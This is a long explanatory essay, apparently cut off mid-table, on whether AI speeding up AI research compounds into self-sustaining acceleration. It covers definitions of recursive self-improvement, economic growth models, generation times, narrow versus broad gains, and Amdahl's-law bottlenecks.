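# Does AI speeding up AI research feed on itself? The feedback loop and the limits set by reliability

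## The claim, and the terms needed to judge it

Recursive self-improvement is a proposed process in which an AI system that is good at AI research helps build a better system, which is in turn better at AI research, and so on. For decades the idea interested mainly mathematicians and philosophers. It became practical in the mid-2020s, when Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies began using the language models they were developing to do much of their programming and some of their research. By late 2026 it had begun to affect company policy. Anthropic announced that it would wait two weeks before using any new advanced model to build that model's successors, as the Greek newspaper Ta Nea reported in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026).

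Few people now dispute that AI helps with AI research, but people disagree about whether the help compounds, with each generation of AI speeding up work on the next by a larger amount, or gives a boost that fades.

### Good's argument

The mathematician Irving John Good put the claim in its classic form in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

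Good's premises imply that the machine is a better designer than any person, but they don't establish how hard the next improvement is to find. Suppose the second generation of a system is twice as good at research as the first, but the remaining improvements are three times as hard to find. The third generation then takes 1.5 times as long to arrive as the second did. If the remaining improvements are only 1.5 times as hard to find, the third generation takes three quarters as long as the second, and progress speeds up.

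In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers stated a premise that would fill the gap. His "proportionality thesis" holds that a rise in intelligence always brings a proportionate rise in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Cunningham (2026) quotes it in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a survey of usage since Good. The thesis is not logically guaranteed, which is why the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object to Good's "unquestionably" in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They argue that the explosion may never come if ideas get harder to find, or if the loop runs short of an input it needs.

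The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later than the argument. Cunningham and colleagues credit its popularity to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who extended Good's reasoning in the 2000s. Yudkowsky pictured a "seed AI", a program designed to understand and rewrite itself. The Alignment Forum's page *Recursive Self-Improvement* emphasizes the word "recursive": a system that merely improves itself may do so in even steps, whereas one that improves its *ability* to improve takes larger steps each time. The present-day version involves a company's line of models rather than a program working alone on its own source code. Building each new model takes thousands of people, many chips and the current model.

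### What people mean by "recursive self-improvement"

Writers now use the term for at least three different things. METR, a nonprofit that measures the capabilities and risks of AI systems, distinguishes some of them by name in a research note.

In the loosest sense of the term, any feedback from AI capabilities to AI improvement counts as recursive self-improvement. The note lists the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Elon Musk and the forum LessWrong under this sense. The programmer Willison (2026) uses the term for the time "when AI systems help train their successors". OpenAI, quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, seems to have meant something similar when it reported "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in current systems. In this sense the claim is plainly true but settles very little. Cunningham and colleagues point out that almost any technology since the dawn of humanity has contributed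 to its own improvement, and Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay, describes using AI to improve AI as a longstanding practice in the field.

A much stricter sense of recursive self-improvement requires full automation. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and they add that "we are not there yet". The press often uses the term this way too. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, defines it as building better versions "without human guidance". But a month before Anthropic's essay, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied the same term to Anthropic's report that AI was helping to speed up AI research. Someone who read both pieces could conclude that Anthropic had seen early signs of recursive self-improvement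 in May but had none to show in June. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has since distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which an AI autonomously builds its successor, from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speedup in the productivity of AI companies.

The remaining sense concerns how the pace of progress changes over time. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom METR's note cites as an example, reserves the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Cunningham and colleagues drop the disputed term and ask about *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning that AI systems are enough to keep AI progress accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training chips. In their simplest model, this happens when a 1% improvement in algorithms makes further improvements arrive more than 1% faster.

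Full automation and self-sustaining acceleration can each occur without the other. An AI company might run without any people and still slow down because each advance was harder to find than the last. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, calls the first stage of automation "adequacy", the point at which machines can just barely keep a sector producing by themselves, "painstakingly limping along". A laboratory at that stage could be fully automated, but it would lose most of its speed without its people. Research could also speed up a great deal while people still chose the problems. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that the report's argument overlooked substantial acceleration before full automation.

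Whether AI's help compounds is therefore a question about self-sustaining acceleration. A better term for the loose sense is *feedback loop*, which may be weak or strong. The strict sense is better called *full automation of AI research*, meaning that AI systems do every step without people.

### How a model gets better

AI research consists of many small cycles inside a large one. A researcher has an *idea*, for example that the model might plan better if its training text contained more worked solutions to mathematical problems. Someone, or some AI system, writes the *code* that prepares the text and changes the training program. The *experiment* is to train two small models, one with the extra solutions and one without. If the new version scores slightly higher, the result needs *interpretation*, because the gain could be real or could come from chance, a bug, or test questions that slipped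 into the training text. If it looks real, someone must make a *decision* about whether to include the change in the next large model, where it competes with many other candidates and may behave differently at scale. The company then commits to the *training run*, which takes far more computing power than the trials did. The finished model is then used to work on the next round of ideas.

Most of these cycles are routine work. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes days of adjusting settings, running thousands of tests and getting more performance out of the same hardware. Anthropic's essay divides the work into engineering (code, infrastructure and overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments and interpreting the results). Anthropic says its model Claude already matches or beats skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but still has large gaps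 when the work requires choosing the goal.

Published research shows a similar division. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers on self-improving systems by what each system improves and who validates the improvement. Nearly all the papers concern systems that improve against a fixed outside test, such as a program that checks an answer, while people audit the outcome. Systems that also rewrite their own standard of "better" are rare. Work inside the companies could be further along, since outsiders see only what the companies publish.

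The cycle needs several inputs, and better AI does not increase all of them. People and AI systems both supply labour, and running AI systems takes computing power ("compute"). *Experiment compute* is for trying out ideas, and *training compute* is for training the final model on data. Cunningham and colleagues connect these inputs in two stages. First, human labour, AI capabilities and experiment compute produce better algorithms. Those algorithms, training compute and data then produce a more capable model.

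The link between the stages is *algorithmic efficiency*, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same level with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026 because of better algorithms.

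The definition of self-sustaining acceleration holds outside inputs fixed because AI companies keep buying more chips, which would speed up progress even if AI contributed nothing to research. A faster rise in capabilities is evidence for a strong feedback loop only if the extra chips and people don't fully explain it.

### From a fast task to fast progress

Claims about AI speeding up research usually come as a multiple, which may refer to a single task, a person, a whole company's output, or the *pace of progress*. The field calls the multiple for a person *uplift*, meaning how many times more someone produces with AI than without it. The pace of progress is how fast the capabilities of new models rise per year.

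These measures can differ widely, as the example of a furniture workshop shows. Suppose a joiner makes one chair in an eight-hour day and spends two of those hours sawing. A new machine does the sawing in two minutes, a sixtyfold speedup on that task. The joiner still has six hours of other work per chair, so the uplift is only about a third. The workshop gains even less, perhaps a tenth more chairs sold, because every chair must dry for a week in a varnishing room that was already nearly full. The pace of progress, meaning how much better each year's chairs are than last year's, barely changes, because it depends on customers sitting on the chairs for months and reporting what breaks.

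AI research also has bottlenecks like the varnishing room, and experiment compute is one of them. But unlike a better chair, a better model helps to build the next one, and the comparison leaves out this difference, which gives Good's argument its force.

Anthropic's figures for 2026 vary in much the same way. In one incident described in its essay, Claude spent about two hours on a fault that would normally have taken an engineer two to three days. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in October, in informal polls and interviews, staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR considered the poll answers very weak evidence, partly because one person's uplift is not the acceleration of a company, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no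 ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). For the company as a whole, the only measure is a rough proxy based on code output. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the pace of progress had roughly doubled.

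Anthropic also reports that a small training program ran about 52 times as fast after Claude rewrote it. The figure fits none of these headings, and Anthropic warns that it depends heavily on how inefficient the original program was.

### Measuring capability

Measuring the pace of AI progress requires a scale for capability, and two are in common use. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI, which also covers models it has not released. The index misses work that is hard to grade, so it may overstate how much better a model has become at open-ended research.

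METR's *time horizon* measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR records how long skilled people need for each task in a set, runs the model on the same tasks and estimates how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The 80% time horizon, which is shorter, is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Anthropic's essay says Claude Opus 4.6 can do 12-hour tasks, meaning tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, however long the model spends on them.

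The 50% horizon doesn't capture dependability, since a model fails half the tasks of that length and someone has to find out which ones. The 80% horizon sets a higher bar but still leaves out the *checking effort*, the human or machine work needed to find the one wrong result in five. Both horizons relate to *reliability*, which is the probability that a system completes a given task correctly and how far that probability holds across repeated attempts and different types of task.

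Steady progress of the kind seen in recent years appears as a straight line on the ECI, and an acceleration would make that line steeper. On the time horizon, the same progress appears as a regular doubling, and an acceleration would shorten the doubling time.

### Two expectations

Some people expect the loop to compound once AI is reliable enough to carry research from idea to result. Anthropic's essay starts from the observation that breakthroughs in AI are years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and models are getting good at this work. If people only choose the direction, each can steer far more work than before, so even a model that never acquires good research judgement would bring "compounding acceleration". The bolder step in the argument is to treat judgement as another skill that models lack at first and later learn.

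Forecasts of how soon this might happen vary. In May, Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 455* that a model might train its successor from end to end within a year or two, probably a small model first, though he did not expect it in 2026. After METR's November report, the blogger TheZvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation put "full RSI" less than a year away. Salvaggio reports that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel predicted AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of months.

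The other camp expects friction to keep progress near its existing trend. Lambert named this position in *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in his newsletter Interconnects. He says the compounding story rests on three assumptions: that the loop is closed, so models keep producing better models; that it amplifies itself, with each gain larger than the last; and that it continues without losing efficiency. Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to AI development, but he thinks friction weakens all three assumptions and that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

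Lambert's first friction is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents, meaning AI systems that act on their own over many steps, do well at improving a single number, such as a model's prediction error. The best researchers make many ideas work together across many measures at once, and users don't always find a model that scores better more productive. Lambert remembers the excitement over "AutoML", the automated search for model designs, during his doctorate between 2017 and 2022, but AutoML never changed his job.

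Adding agents also has diminishing returns. A researcher gains a lot from three or four, and some people can use 30 or 40, but very few could think up 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day, and copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions. Lambert also expects organisational friction, which he considers minor, because people decide who gets the chips and no company is likely to hand billions of dollars' worth of them to unsupervised machines.

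Lambert had already made a similar argument in *State of play of AI progress*, his April 2025 reply to the scenario forecast *AI 2027*. He wrote that progress was too closely tied to growing compute to become a self-fulfilling loop. He also borrowed Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea of a "complexity brake", in which each further step becomes harder as science comes closer to understanding intelligence.

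Lambert still expected 2026 to feel like a huge step, and he allows that AI may soon be able to do the work of most remote workers. He disagrees with Anthropic's essay mainly about research judgement. Anthropic suspects that models will learn it as they have learned other skills, but Lambert expects them to level off because there are too many possible research directions and no single target defines success.

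## Growth models: when a speedup compounds and when it fades

Lambert and Anthropic disagree about which of two opposing effects is stronger. Each improvement to AI helps with finding the next one, but also leaves a harder one to find. Economists have had equations for this kind of problem since the 1990s. The equations don't determine which effect is stronger, but they show how strong the help must be for progress to keep accelerating on its own, and several people have now tried to quantify it.

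### Why research tends to slow down

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In their version, A stands for algorithmic efficiency and Ȧ ("A-dot") for the amount by which it rises in a year. Ȧ depends on the number of researchers, L, and on the efficiency they have already reached:

Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ is usually one or less, because people working on a problem at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

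The exponent on A is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. If it is −0.5, then once algorithms are twice as efficient, the same researchers add only 71% as much efficiency per year, because the easy ideas are gone. The yearly percentage gain falls to 35% of what it was, because the smaller gain is measured against a doubled level.

That proportion, Ȧ divided by A, is the growth rate. If the elasticity is one, doubling the efficiency doubles the yearly gain, so the growth rate stays constant and efficiency grows exponentially. Above one, each doubling takes less time than the last. Below one, growth slows unless the number of researchers keeps rising. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies that put the elasticity well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Studies of software and AI algorithms also find that efficiency gains don't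 sustain themselves without another source of feedback.

### Adding AI to the research staff

AI could supply that feedback, because better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop and calculate its strength by multiplying the elasticities of its two links. If a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes models 0.6% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability produces 1.5% more improvements, the loop's strength is 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9.

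Writing C for capabilities and ε(Ȧ, A) for the elasticity of Ȧ with respect to A, progress accelerates by itself when

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

With a self-feedback of −0.5 and a core loop of 0.9, the total is 0.4. AI's help is substantial here, because each doubling of efficiency now cuts the growth rate to about 66% rather than 35%. But growth still fades. If later models turned the same capability into nearly twice as many improvements, the core loop could reach 1.7 and the total 1.2. Each doubling would then raise the growth rate by about 15%. Starting from a first doubling that takes 12 months, the cases run as follows:

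| Total elasticity | Growth rate after one doubling | Second doubling takes | Sixth doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 66% of the original | 18 months | 96 months |
| 1.0 | unchanged | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 115% of the original | 10 months | 6 months |

A company in the first row would slow down even though its AI systems became more useful every year. In the last row, the doubling times shrink fast enough that infinitely many doublings fit into less than eight years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this case, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Real progress would hit some limit first. The elasticities can also change along the way, so a total above one today could produce a temporary growth spurt.

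The condition assumes a fixed stock of chips. In a fuller version of the model, more capable systems earn more money, which buys more chips for training and experiments. These economic loops could raise the total above one even if the core loop alone would not. Cunningham and colleagues expect them to work more slowly than the core loop and have not yet estimated their strength.

### How strong the loop is now

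To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues combine people, AI labour and experiment compute into a single quantity, research effort. They rearrange the inequality into a product of three factors, and this product must still exceed one.

The first factor is the return to research, which is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. This return reflects the growing difficulty of finding ideas. When growth is steady, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and chips of the leading companies, which gives a return of about one.

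Another factor is how much a gain in efficiency raises capability. Based on the relationship between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the paper estimates this factor at 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. The estimate assumes that better algorithms and more training chips are interchangeable.

The remaining factor is how much research effort rises when models gain one ECI point. The other two multiply to 6.5, so this one must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research more than about 15% more productive.

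The estimate of how much each point raises productivity is much rougher. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported getting four times as much done with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

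These percentages apply to each ECI point, and the recent pace is close to 15 points a year. At 15 points a year, the required 15% per point compounds to a factor of about 8.1 a year, or closer to 10 without rounding, since the model works in logarithms. The estimated 9% compounds to a factor of about 3.6. To meet the requirement, a company whose AI tools made it four times as productive this year would need them to make it more than 30 times as productive next year.

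The 9% figure is too high for two reasons. People tend to overestimate their own uplift, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Labour is also only one part of research effort, so a fourfold gain for engineers produces a smaller gain for research as a whole.

Averaging over 16 points, however, may understate the current value of a point, because early coding agents may have contributed almost nothing and most of the gain may have come from recent models. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, each of those was worth about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of a point to be rising, and their result does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

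The threshold depends on how fast algorithms improve. Published estimates range from 1.5 times a year for the pretraining of small models to ten times a year for the whole development process. At ten times a year, with research effort still tripling, the return to research would be about two and the threshold would drop below 8% per point, which the current loop would already meet. But tenfold progress fits badly with the rest of the calibration. Training compute has grown by four to five times a year, which adds 9 or 10 ECI points on the paper's slope. Tripling efficiency adds 7 more, bringing the total slightly above the observed pace. Increasing efficiency tenfold would instead add 15, for a total of around 25 points a year, far more than the leading models have gained.

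Another way to estimate the value of a point doesn't require asking staff to judge their own productivity. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems by a number for how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the existing one. Estimates from 2023 imply that this second number is between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, running AI systems would have to take up about half of all research spending for the loop to reach the threshold, while at 0.15 even the entire budget would fall just short. The paper assumes the share is still low, though OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running models for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

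### Why Naam finds a much weaker loop

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, reached a more sceptical result in a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion. He estimates that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas on Cunningham and colleagues' figures it would need to be less than twice as strong. Both calculations put the loop below the threshold, but a few good model releases might double its strength, while a tenfold increase would probably require a change in how AI research works.

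The choice of measure for research output can account for most of this disagreement. Naam's follow-up post, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, cites OpenAI's figures for its own researchers, who each used 124 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If 1.6 replaces the engineers' fourfold gain in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, over the same 16 points and with the other two factors unchanged, each point is worth about 3%. The loop then has about a fifth of the strength it needs, which is the stronger end of Naam's range. A gain of 1.3 times would give the weaker end.

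Engineers tend to overestimate the speedup, while a count of experiments misses any improvement in how well researchers choose them. The supply of chips may also hold the count down however good the models are. OpenAI's 1.6 may cover less progress than assumed, and if models gained only eight points, the same figure implies a feedback loop twice as strong. I would therefore treat the two estimates as a range that reflects poor data on research output rather than conflicting theories.

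### What full automation would change

Both estimates describe AI as an assistant to human researchers. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what would happen once AI systems did all the research while the stock of chips stayed fixed. The answer depends on a number they call r. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a LessWrong post, explains that r is the number of times the software's performance doubles each time the total research input so far doubles.

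With full automation, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If r is above one, the larger workforce more than makes up for the problems getting harder, and each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is below one, each doubling takes longer, which is known as a "software fizzle".

In Jones's notation, r is λ divided by β, the same quantity as Cunningham and colleagues' return to research. At present, that return is multiplied by the partial help AI gives, which on their figures is a little over half of what the threshold requires. In Eth and Davidson's model, full automation would raise the multiplier to one, and whether the speedup compounds or fades would then depend only on r.

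Eth and Davidson estimate r from history by comparing how fast software has improved in several areas of machine learning and computer science with how fast the number of researchers working on it has grown. They find that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts r above one.

Small differences in the estimated growth rates can put r above or below one. If efficiency triples in a year while the number of researchers doubles, r is about 1.6. If the number of researchers also triples, r is exactly one. If it triples while efficiency grows only 2.5 times, one of the lower estimates of algorithmic progress, r is about 0.8. All of these growth rates appear among the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect. The estimates come from years in which researchers had ever more chips for their experiments. If the extra chips produced some of the efficiency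 gains, r is lower for a workforce that grows while its supply of chips doesn't.

Naam doubts the assumption about the workforce. He notes that in Eth and Davidson's illustrative model, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues assumes that doubling research labour speeds up software improvement by 2.6 times. Naam argues that experiments with teams of AI agents show much smaller gains. If output grew as the number of agents raised to the power 0.1, doubling output would take 1,024 times as many agents. He thinks the best evidence on large teams points to even weaker returns. His evidence mostly concerns how much harder a problem a larger team can solve. Research also includes many separate questions that agents can work on at once, and Naam accepts that the number of independent jobs completed can grow in proportion to the number of agents.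 The value of a million AI researchers would depend on how much of AI research can be divided this way.

Even if r is below one, full automation could bring a very large speedup before it fades, partly because a company could run many automated researchers. Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, expects each one to do about 50 times as much work per week as a person, because current systems already work about ten times as fast and don't stop for nights or weekends.

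Suppose automation multiplies research effort by 100 overnight, but progress speeds up only tenfold because some of the work is duplicated. If r is 0.5, each later doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate to 71% of what it was. If efficiency had been tripling every year, its first doubling after automation would take about four weeks instead of seven and a half months, and a tenfold gain would take under five months instead of two years. Growth would slow from the first day but would not return to its old rate for about 20 months. By then efficiency would have risen a hundredfold, which would have taken more than four years at the old rate.

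### The time it takes to go around the loop

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, so a better algorithm makes the research staff more capable at once. In practice, someone has to test the algorithm, train a new model with it and deploy that model. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, he argues that earlier growth models neglected it and so made an explosion look easier than it is.

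If each trip around the loop takes six months, only 20 trips fit into a decade. Each trip adds a finite amount, so capabilities can't reach infinity by any particular date. They can still grow faster than exponentially if each trip brings a larger proportional gain than the one before. Capabilities can become infinite in a finite time only if the trips get shorter quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into that time.

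Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI systems working to double computer speeds. If the first doubling takes two years, the AI researchers then run twice as fast and need one year for the next, then half a year, and so on, so the total time never exceeds four years. But if successive generations took one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year, and so on, the total time would grow without limit and there would be no explosion, even if each new system were enormously better than the last.

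Generation times probably have a minimum. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, but Ord expects that loop to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself doesn't change. Better pretraining, the long first stage of training on large amounts of text, takes months to produce results, and a new technique for making chips can take decades. He therefore considers it quite plausible that growth will go through several phases. It would start at its human pace and speed up as machines shorten the cycle. Once the cycle can't get any shorter, growth would continue at a much faster but steady exponential rate, then level off as improvements run out.

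Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes the delay in his own equation. He borrows the reproduction number from the study of epidemics, where it is the number of further infections each infection causes. In his model, it is the extra research productivity that an improvement brings back through the loop, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the number is above one, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle, but if it is below one, the improvement's effects die away.

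The reproduction number determines whether gains grow, and the length of the cycle limits how fast. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, an initial advantage can grow by at most 20% per cycle, or 44% a year, however many researchers and chips a company adds. With a three-month cycle, it can at most slightly more than double each year. Anthropic's two-week wait before using a new model to build its successors would lengthen a six-month cycle by about 8%.

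In Burtsev's model, adding people and chips speeds up progress but doesn't change the reproduction number, because the gains and the harder problems both arrive sooner. Fast progress is therefore weak evidence that the loop is self-amplifying. A loop that has only just crossed the threshold can also be mistaken for ordinary progress, because it amplifies very slowly at first.

Amplification can also end as the current approach to AI nears exhaustion. In one version of the model, the difficulty of further progress is inversely proportional to the distance left before that point. If the reproduction number starts at 3 and the gain stays constant, it falls below one after two thirds of the distance has been covered. A new kind of model could extend the distance and restart amplification.

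Burtsev's model also allows several companies to accelerate together when none could do so alone. For example, two companies might each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements. If each also gains 0.4 from the other, through published ideas, departing staff or shared tools, the pair has a reproduction number of 1.1. An estimate from a single company, such as the 9% based on Anthropic's engineers, could miss these gains between companies.

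Ord identifies a different limit on what can be inferred from the 9%. That figure describes the loop over one stretch of progress, but an explosion depends on how the loop behaves over the whole course of progress. He treats an elasticity above one as limited evidence for an explosion and an elasticity below one as limited evidence against it. He would also look at whether the elasticity is rising and how far the generation time can fall.

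### Whether the gains would be narrow

A loop could also accelerate without improving all capabilities equally. Companies can train and test AI most easily on tasks with a clear score, such as making a program run faster, and the loop depends on those skills first. AI systems might get better at improving benchmark scores faster and faster, while their ability to run a business or judge an unfamiliar situation improves at the old pace.

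Cunningham and colleagues allow for this possibility by splitting C into narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, and broad capabilities, which have value in the wider economy. Only narrow capabilities appear in the condition for accelerating algorithms. For broad capabilities to accelerate as well, better algorithms must remain useful outside the narrow field. Suppose the narrow loop has a total elasticity of 1.2, but every 1% rise in efficiency weakens the effect of algorithms on broad capabilities by 0.3%. The total elasticity for broad capabilities is then 0.9, so their growth slows even as algorithms improve ever faster.

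The supply of training data is one reason to expect this. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that checking an answer to a mathematical problem is easier than finding one. An AI system can therefore write many problems, keep the solutions that pass the check and use them to train its successor. The same method works for much of programming. It works less well where good answers are hard to tell from bad ones, and there AI may need new methods that learn more from each example.

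The best evidence of acceleration so far comes from narrow tasks. Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI, points out that METR's finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic concerns "well-specified tasks". Common measures can also exaggerate how general an improvement is. Ord compares METR's time horizon to the average time a machine runs between failures. As a system nears perfect reliability on one set of tasks, that average approaches infinity, while its success rate only approaches 100%. The system could have an infinite time horizon and still lack a person's creativity or ability to keep learning on the job.

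Cunningham and colleagues reply that progress in a narrow field may spill over into other fields. An AI system that searches for ways to raise benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, or one that lets a model keep learning while people use it. Either would help with the tasks where training data is scarce. This spillover is possible because the narrow field is AI research, where a better learning algorithm can apply to any task, unlike an improvement to a chess program, which only makes it better at chess.

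Patel thinks AI research resembles the kinds of mathematics at which AI has improved quickly, because researchers can check their results and much of the work consists of persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. Once AI matches the best human researchers, he expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times as many training environments (simulated tasks on which models practise) as companies have now.

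More environments would help with broad skills only if AI can also find reliable ways to score the work done in them. A small change to a training program is easy to score, but testing a new idea about how models should learn may take a large training run whose benefits appear months later, on tasks that nobody had thought to measure. Patel's comparison with mathematics therefore supports a fast narrow loop better than the spillover. If the spillover does happen, AI should improve faster at work that is hard to grade, and a rise in benchmark scores can't show that.

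## How the slowest step limits the whole research process

AI speeds up some steps of research far more than others. A team whose model writes code in minutes may still wait weeks for the training run that shows whether the code was useful. The growth models leave out this difference because they treat research effort as a single quantity that AI increases.

### A cycle with one fast step

Suppose a team needs ten working days to take an idea from proposal to decision. It spends four days on coding, three on experiments, two on judgement (choosing the idea and interpreting the result) and one on checking. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any other numbers.

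If AI makes coding ten times as fast, coding takes 0.4 days instead of four, and the other steps still take six. The cycle shrinks from ten days to 6.4, so the team works 1.56 times as fast. If coding were instant, the cycle would take six days, a speedup of 1.67. Even if AI did everything except the experiments instantly, the three days of experiments would limit the speedup to 3.3.

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about computers with many processors, and engineers now call the rule Amdahl's law. If a step takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, then

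speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The term 1 − p is the time spent on everything else, and p/s is the time the faster step still takes. However large s gets, the speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − p). For coding, p is 0.4, which gives the limit of 1.67.

If AI sped up only coding, the feedback loop would therefore fade quickly. The first tenfold speedup saves the team 3.6 days per cycle, but a second saves only a third of a day, because by then experiments take up 47% of the cycle and coding only 6%. Doubling the speed of every step would save more time than making coding instant.

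Saving the same amount of time speeds up research more when the cycle is already short. If AI took over the two days of judgement at the start, the cycle would drop from ten days to eight, and the team would work 25% faster. If coding were already instant, removing those two days would cut the cycle from six days to four, and the team would work 50% faster. Early automation can therefore bring only a small speedup even if a large one follows. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* warns that when AI has automated 95% of a process, the remaining 5% can limit the speed of the whole. But if that 5% is a share of the original time, Amdahl's law still allows up to a twentyfold speedup.

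Amdahl's law applies to a fixed list of steps that a team carries out one after another. Teams can get around it by working on several ideas at once, for example by writing the code for one experiment while another runs. The number of ideas they finish per month then depends on which resource runs out first. Faster coding lets a company run more experiments if it has idle chips, but if the chips are already busy, the additional experiments have to wait.

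A team can also redesign the cycle. If it writes twice as much code per idea and uses the extra code to make its experiments run twice as fast, coding takes 0.8 days and experiments take 1.5. The whole cycle then takes 5.3 days, a 1.9-fold speedup, which is more than instant coding could achieve in the old process. But redesign can be slow. Technologik gives the example of Indian drug makers in the 1990s, who used much cheaper manufacturing processes to get around the bottlenecks of Western research but needed years of trial and regulatory work to do it.

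### How far labour can replace compute

In Amdahl's law, time saved on coding makes up for time spent on experiments. But the law has no way to represent a team that needs fewer experiments because it has more researchers to plan them. Economists describe such trade-offs with the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The usual formula is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES:

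Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed at which algorithms improve, K is experiment compute, and L is research labour from people and AI together. All three equal 1 today. The weight α reflects how much compute matters at the start, and ρ (rho) determines how well compute and labour can replace each other. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), equals 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is −1, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law.

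If ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, and a fixed supply of compute limits how far progress can go. With equal weights and compute (K) held at 1, L^ρ shrinks to zero as L grows without limit, and progress (Y) approaches 0.5^(1/ρ). This limit is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7, at ρ = −0.4, and 0.5^(−5), or 32, at ρ = −0.2.

| ρ | σ | Speed with 100 times the labour | With a million times | With unlimited labour |
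|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |

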